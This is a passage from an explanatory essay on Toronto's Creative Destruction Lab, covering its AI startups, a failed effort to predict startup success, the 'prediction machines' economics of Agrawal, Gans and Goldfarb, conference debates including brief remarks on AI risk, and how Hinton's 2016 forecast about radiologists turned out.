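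Hemmadi names Ada, which sells AI agents, among CDL's most successful Canadian alumni but does not say which stream it attended. Investors valued Ada at US$1.2 billion in 2021, when technology company valuations were unusually high. Unless Ada has sold shares since then, CDL's method would still use that valuation.

BenchSci has the best-documented connection. Its founders had built software that helps scientists choose antibodies. In 2016, Liran Belenzon, then an MBA student at Rotman, urged them to apply to CDL, according to University of Toronto's *With Google's backing, U of T startup BenchSci uses AI to create*. Belenzon became the company's chief executive and is now a mentor in Toronto's AI stream. According to his Creative Destruction Lab profile, *Liran Belenzon*, BenchSci has raised more than $200 million and has 250 employees. CDL seems to have helped by bringing a business student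 together with scientists, a benefit that a count of mentoring hours would not capture. But BenchSci had also worked with two other University of Toronto startup programs, which may deserve some of the credit.

DarwinAI was in the 2018/19 group in Toronto. On the AI stream's application page, Creative Destruction Lab (CDL) quotes DarwinAI's chief executive, Sheldon Fernandez, as saying that several CDL mentors had invested in the company and that the program had introduced it to the institutions that led its funding round. CDL hopes the stream will work this way. Apple bought DarwinAI in early 2024 but didn't announce a price, so outsiders can't tell whether the sale was good for the founders or the mentors who had invested.

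GPTZero, which makes software that detects AI-written text, is much younger. The University of Toronto's *Finding ChatGPT* reported that the company had recently begun consulting with CDL. GPTZero raised US$10 million in 2024. That is a promising start, but the company launched only in 2023, and its founders had a success before most startups would have applied to CDL.

These six are companies that people chose to write about. About 34 of the 253 startups from 2018/19 had closed by mid-2023, and neither CDL's publicity nor the research names them. A founder who wants a fairer picture could ask CDL for a full list of one year's AI startups and look up every company on it.

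### The attempt to predict success

In October 2018, the Government of Canada (2018) announced $25 million for a project that would involve more than 1,300 startups over four years. It estimated that the startups could create up to 22,000 jobs. CDL usually measures success by how valuable its companies become, which wouldn't show whether those jobs appeared, because a company can become very valuable with few employees.

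The project changed course after its early results. Sennik told Hemmadi that, for very young companies, "the useful thing isn't a score that ranks ventures", and that CDL had turned to studying why some succeed. In April 2021, after CDL revised its budget, CDL and the government agreed to reduce the grant, and the government ended up paying about $17 million. The whole project cost about $69 million, but most of that went to salaries for people who ran CDL's programs and built the dataset, so it would be wrong to say CDL spent $69 million on a failed model.

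CDL hasn't published how well its own models predicted success. In *From Application to Graduation*, a capstone project with CDL's data, Turi, Garg and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a narrower outcome, whether a startup would complete all four main sessions, from what CDL knew about it before admission. About a third of the startups completed all four.

Their best model correctly predicted whether a company would graduate about 63% of the time for companies outside its training data, while guessing that none would graduate was right 66.5% of the time. The model did far better on the companies it was trained on, which suggests that it had memorized them instead of finding a pattern that held for others. No single fact about a startup correlated more than very weakly with graduating.

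The team blamed missing data, founders' self-reported answers, and differences in how mentors judged companies. Luck must also play some part, because nobody could predict from an application form which mentors would miss a session. Graduating is different from succeeding in business, so a model might do better at predicting which companies survive or raise money.

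## The view of AI that founders were given, and how it has held up

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, the economists who help run CDL, argue that machine learning makes prediction cheap. They define prediction as using the information one has to fill in missing information, which includes working out whether a photograph shows a cat as well as forecasting next week's sales.

In McKinsey's *The economics of artificial intelligence* (2018), Agrawal compared AI with semiconductors, which made arithmetic cheap. People first did more of the arithmetic they were already doing, then turned other problems into arithmetic, including photography, which had relied on chemistry. Cheap arithmetic also raised the value of the things people used with it, such as the parts of digital cameras, and lowered the value of what it replaced, such as film.

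Agrawal expected cheap prediction to work the same way. Companies would forecast their inventory needs more often, and engineers would treat driving as a prediction problem by asking what a good human driver would do next. Human prediction would lose value. Three things would become more valuable: data, because the systems learn from it; judgment, meaning deciding how much each possible outcome matters; and the ability to act on a prediction. One CDL startup had built an accurate forecast of yogurt demand, but Agrawal said it was worth nothing until a grocer used it to decide how much to buy.

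This view is slightly discouraging for founders, because a startup that sells predictions is selling something that is getting cheaper, while the grocer owns the sales data and the shelves. It suggests that founders should secure data and a customer who will act on the predictions before they improve the model much further.

### What the startups taught the economists

The startups influenced the economists. In a talk at Google summarized by The Waiter's Pad (2018), Goldfarb and Agrawal said they wrote their first book partly because of "the flood of companies coming into our lab". Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had been working more and more with AI companies since 2012, according to the Rotman School's page on their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). According to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, CDL also helped pay for NBER's first conference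 on the economics of AI, in September 2017.

The startups probably prompted the work and provided examples more than they contributed to the theory. Asking what a new technology makes cheaper is ordinary economics, and the three had already spent years studying the internet that way.

Their second book, *Power and Prediction* (2022), came out of their disappointment with AI's effect on most businesses. Goldfarb said in University of Toronto's *Power and prediction* that they had expected a revolution and had seen one at a few companies such as Google and Amazon. But by 2021, most of the businesses they dealt with had found only small uses for AI. The economists considered whether AI was less exciting than they had thought, but decided that companies had to change whole systems before they could benefit much.

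Morris quotes the economists in a review of *Power and Prediction* as saying that their first book "only told part of the story", the part about point solutions. A point solution improves one prediction without changing anything around it. Goldfarb's example of a system was a hospital emergency department. If AI helps the staff at the door judge who is seriously ill, they may send more patients for a certain test, and the hospital then needs more people to run the test. If the predictions become good enough, some patients could skip the test and go straight to treatment, but only if the people treating them agree to work that way.

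Goldfarb thought startups had an advantage because a new company can build a system without persuading anyone to give up the old one. This is more encouraging than the yogurt example but compatible with it, because a startup depends on grocers if it sells them forecasts, but not if it opens its own grocery. Goldfarb called the 30-year vision for health care extraordinary but the five-year timeline "really, really hard", and a company that has just raised its first money can rarely wait even five years. Many founders will therefore have to sell a point solution first, even if they hope to build a whole system later.

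The revision is also hard to test. If AI had changed most businesses by 2021, the first book would have looked right. Since it hadn't, the economists could say that systems take time. Steam and electricity did spread slowly, but a technology that never fulfilled its promise would look much the same in its early years.

### The conference and its range of opinion

CDL also presented its ideas at Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, an annual conference in Toronto that began in December 2015. The announcement, *Conference on the Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2015), said the event would focus on business opportunities and was "not a computer science conference". The guests were to include researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, founders of AI companies, investors, bank executives and writers of books about AI. Agrawal's page on the event, *Machine Learning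 & The Market for Intelligence Conference* (agrawal.ca), also lists the social implications of AI as part of its purpose. About 600 people attended in 2016, and some 40 AI startups took part.

The speakers disagreed about how capable machines would become. According to the University of Toronto, Hinton said in 2015 that researchers were building toward machines that could have a sequence of thoughts, but "we are not there yet". Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, compared the success of AI to the rise of *Homo sapiens*. By 2017, Agrawal was arguing that the question was no longer whether AI would reshape business but when, according to the University of Toronto's *Trudeau gets his geek on at U of T*.

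The researchers on the 2016 panel mostly described what machines couldn't yet do. According to Zhang's summary of the panel, *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* (2017), Yoshua Bengio complained that image systems "cheat" by relying on surface patterns, so that a green background makes them more likely to identify a wild animal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), said that current systems had been "learned" from a fixed set of data and did not keep learning from experience. Bengio joked, "Serious scientists don't give timeline," when the moderator asked when people would be able to converse naturally with machines.

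Suzanne Gildert, a founder of the robot company Sanctuary AI, was far bolder. At the 2019 conference, she proposed breaking human work into 120 abilities, skills and kinds of knowledge, then improving robots on each until they could do any job, according to BetaKit's *Despite rapid AI growth, CDL conference emphasizes need to move slow*. Her proposal does not fit easily with the economists' first book, in which they expected employers to want more human judgment and action. Yet the author biography for *Prediction Machines, Updated and Expanded*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, lists Agrawal as a cofounder of Sanctuary. Agrawal may have thought such robots were a long way off, or that they were worth backing even if they were unlikely.

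### Whether anyone discussed the risks

Speakers discussed risks from advanced AI, though they seem to have spent more time on business and jobs. Agrawal knew of the concerns before the AI stream opened. The participant list for the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI*, a January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, includes him, Bostrom, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and several researchers working on making powerful AI safe.

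Bostrom's presence at CDL's first conference brought the subject of losing control of AI to Toronto, but his reported remark there was about how large the change would be. The clearest early statement about losing control came from the astronaut Chris Hadfield. In 2016, he showed the scene from *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL refuses to let a crew member back into the ship. According to the University of Toronto, Hadfield said people worried about how to control the intelligence they were creating without it destroying them, but he was hopeful because people had always got through such challenges.

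In 2019 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave the audience more practical advice. BetaKit reported that he recommended releasing AI systems in stages, so that people could study the effects of each stage before the next, and asked the businesspeople there to find ways to "move slowly" and still make money. This advice goes against the pressure on a startup to finish three objectives every eight weeks.

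Speakers also raised job losses at the first conference, where the Stanford computer scientist Jerry Kaplan warned that the wealthy would need few people to work for them. The Varsity's *Rotman hosts AI industry leaders for machine learning conference* (2018) noted that none of that year's opening business speakers discussed what AI might do to workers or how companies should handle customers' data. In 2019, Gans argued that because nobody knows which jobs an innovation will affect, society should insure itself by teaching young people adaptable skills.

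Agrawal has since suggested that governments keep registries of who is building what. But in The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, he worried more about restrictions, saying people were already dying because health care had been slow to adopt AI.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Hinton made the conference's most famous forecast on the 2016 panel where Bengio joked about timelines. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. A trainee radiologist's essay in The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten. Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he himself found the argument compelling.

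Ten years later, Hinton said in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) that he had only been giving a lecture at a hospital. He may be remembering another occasion, since Zhang described the remark as a joke Hinton often made.

The economists' terms help to show what the forecast left out. Suppose a scan shows a spot on a patient's lung that has a 4% chance of being cancer. Estimating that chance is prediction. Judgment is deciding how bad it would be to miss a cancer compared with doing an unnecessary biopsy (taking a tissue sample). Action is doing the biopsy or calling the patient back in six months.

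If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy for an otherwise healthy patient, a biopsy makes sense when the chance of cancer is above 1 in 50, or 2%. A healthy patient with a predicted 4% chance should therefore have one. For a frail patient, a biopsy might be five times as dangerous, which would raise the threshold to 10%, so a frail patient with the same 4% chance should wait. A machine could predict the 4% without information about whether the patient was healthy or frail.

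But better prediction can also make judgment matter less. If the machine could predict a chance of either 0.1% or 95%, both patients would get the same treatment, and nobody would need to think hard about the threshold. Agrawal's claim that judgment gains value is therefore most likely to hold where predictions are useful but still uncertain, or where cheap predictions lead people to make many more decisions.

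### What happened to the radiologists

The number of radiologists has grown. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 260 in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, while using over 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. American programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, according to figures Gans cites from the writer Deena Mousa. OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* cites a projection by the American College of Radiology that the workforce will keep growing through 2055.

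The shortage continued in late 2026. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarized a market report that found hospitals were buying AI to get through more work, not to replace the people who read scans. MedScout is a company reporting on its own data, but its finding fits the rest of the evidence. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, not 600 radiologists.

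AI doesn't always save radiologists time either. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow the work down, because someone has to check which of their findings are real. Some new practices are trying to organize the whole job around AI. WKNO FM's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reported that these "AI-native" practices claim to make radiologists more efficient and sometimes to improve diagnosis. Their approach is closer to what the economists' second book recommends than adding one more detection tool to a hospital is.

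In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly when he predicted that AI would replace radiologists, and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and expected a radiologist and an AI to interpret most images together.

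In the June 2026 interview, Hinton gave two reasons for the mistake. He had modeled the profession on a former student who didn't much like people and spent his days alone interpreting scans. He had also overlooked that cheaper scans lead to more scans. According to Mousa, diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. If AI took over all of it, and the rest of the work grew in step with the number of scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once they were doing 50% more scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few hard cases, but he said he didn't know whether there would be fewer radiologists.

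Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have done harm even if his forecast had been only a few years early. According to the New Republic, becoming a radiologist takes ten or eleven years after college. Students who skipped medical school in 2016 on his advice would otherwise have finished their training in 2026 or 2027, during the radiologist shortage.

### How well the economists did

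Gans has said he is entitled to "gloat" about what *Prediction Machines* said about Hinton's forecast. The book listed five jobs that people would still do with medical images, at least in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and sometimes overruling the machine. The economists didn't promise that radiologists would do all of these jobs, since other specialists might. Even so, the book was a much better guide than Hinton's advice.

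However, the outcome only partly confirms their theory, which concerns what happens once prediction is inexpensive. Gans himself reports that this hadn't yet happened in much of radiology. Most models in 2025 detected one condition in one type of image, and there often weren't enough well-labeled images to train more. Regulators required a new approval when a company retrained its model, and insurers were reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one error could harm many patients. Radiologists may have kept their jobs partly because people are needed for judgment, and partly because machines couldn't do enough of the prediction or weren't allowed to.

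That also weakens Gans's broader conclusion. He argues that if radiologists are thriving in the job that seemed most exposed to AI, other workers should feel safer. But many other workers have no licensing rules to protect them and no backlog of customers. Hinton's counterexample was call centers, where he thinks cheaper service won't lead to many more calls and AI will replace everyone. His interviewer replied that companies using AI were letting staff spend longer on difficult calls.

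### Agents and theorem provers

Since the first book appeared, AI systems have begun to do things that few people would call prediction, such as working on software for hours without help and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Founders who heard in 2018 that AI makes predictions for a person to use might reasonably wonder whether that description was too narrow.

One defense of the theory is that these systems still predict, since a language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Agrawal had already described driving as predicting what a human driver would do. But when a machine is the first to find a proof, it has no human version of that proof to imitate. If this also counts as prediction, the word covers almost any mental work, and founders can't use the theory to work out which tasks will be left for people.

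When the second book came out, Goldfarb still described AI as prediction technology, not artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human mental abilities). Gans, in a later answer about radiology, put less weight on the machine's limits. He wrote that AI does prediction, but prediction is only one part of a decision, and most jobs consist of many decisions. He pointed to newer work, "The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind", on how AI as a thinking tool complements people's other skills. His answer only partly meets the objection, because an agent that plans and carries out a long task makes many of the decisions itself.

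People could still choose the goals and say which mistakes matter most, but that might not take many people. Goldfarb has pointed out that a decision that looks automated is often one person's decision, typically made at headquarters and applied everywhere. A hospital could set its biopsy thresholds once and let a machine use them on every scan. Human judgment would then be extremely valuable, but almost nobody would be employed to provide it, which most people wouldn't expect on hearing that its value will rise.

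### What AI founders said about their products

It is much harder to show that CDL changed what founders thought. The best evidence on startups' views is a survey that CDL helped recruit for, published by Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2018) in *The Business of AI Startups*. Between May and September 2018, 179 AI companies completed it. Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies, supplied 103 of them, and about 8% of the Crunchbase firms contacted replied. The other 76 came from a list compiled by two German researchers, a notice in a technology newsletter, and CDL's alumni. Bessen and colleagues don't report the CDL companies separately.

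Almost all the companies (98%) strongly agreed that their products enhanced what customers could do, while 55% strongly agreed that their products replaced labor. The comparison is a little unfair because it was easier to qualify as enhancing people. Companies counted as replacing labor if they said their products automated routine tasks or cut labor costs, and nearly every other benefit counted as enhancing people, including helping customers create better products. The 55% figure is more informative, and it rose to 74% for companies whose customers included farms, factories, utilities or transport firms.

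The companies were less positive about jobs. Among those that responded, 46% said their products both created and eliminated jobs at their customers, 26% said their products only created jobs, and 28% said they only eliminated them. The companies expected gains mainly for managers, professionals and marketing staff, and losses in clerical, manual and service work. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have played down the losses to protect their reputations.

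Some results do fit the economists' account. Making predictions or decisions was one of the three benefits companies reported most often, although the survey grouped predictions with decisions, which the economists treat separately. Data also mattered as Agrawal said it would. About 80% of the companies used their customers' data, and only 6% relied entirely on their own. But founders could have learned all this from running their companies rather than from CDL's economists.

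The survey asked companies about their products, and only once, so it can't show whether the program changed anyone's mind. CDL doesn't appear to have published any before-and-after measurement of founders' views of AI. It has transcripts of what founders and mentors said at each session, so researchers could check whether founders began to talk about prediction and judgment as the year went on, and whether they ever brought up safety.
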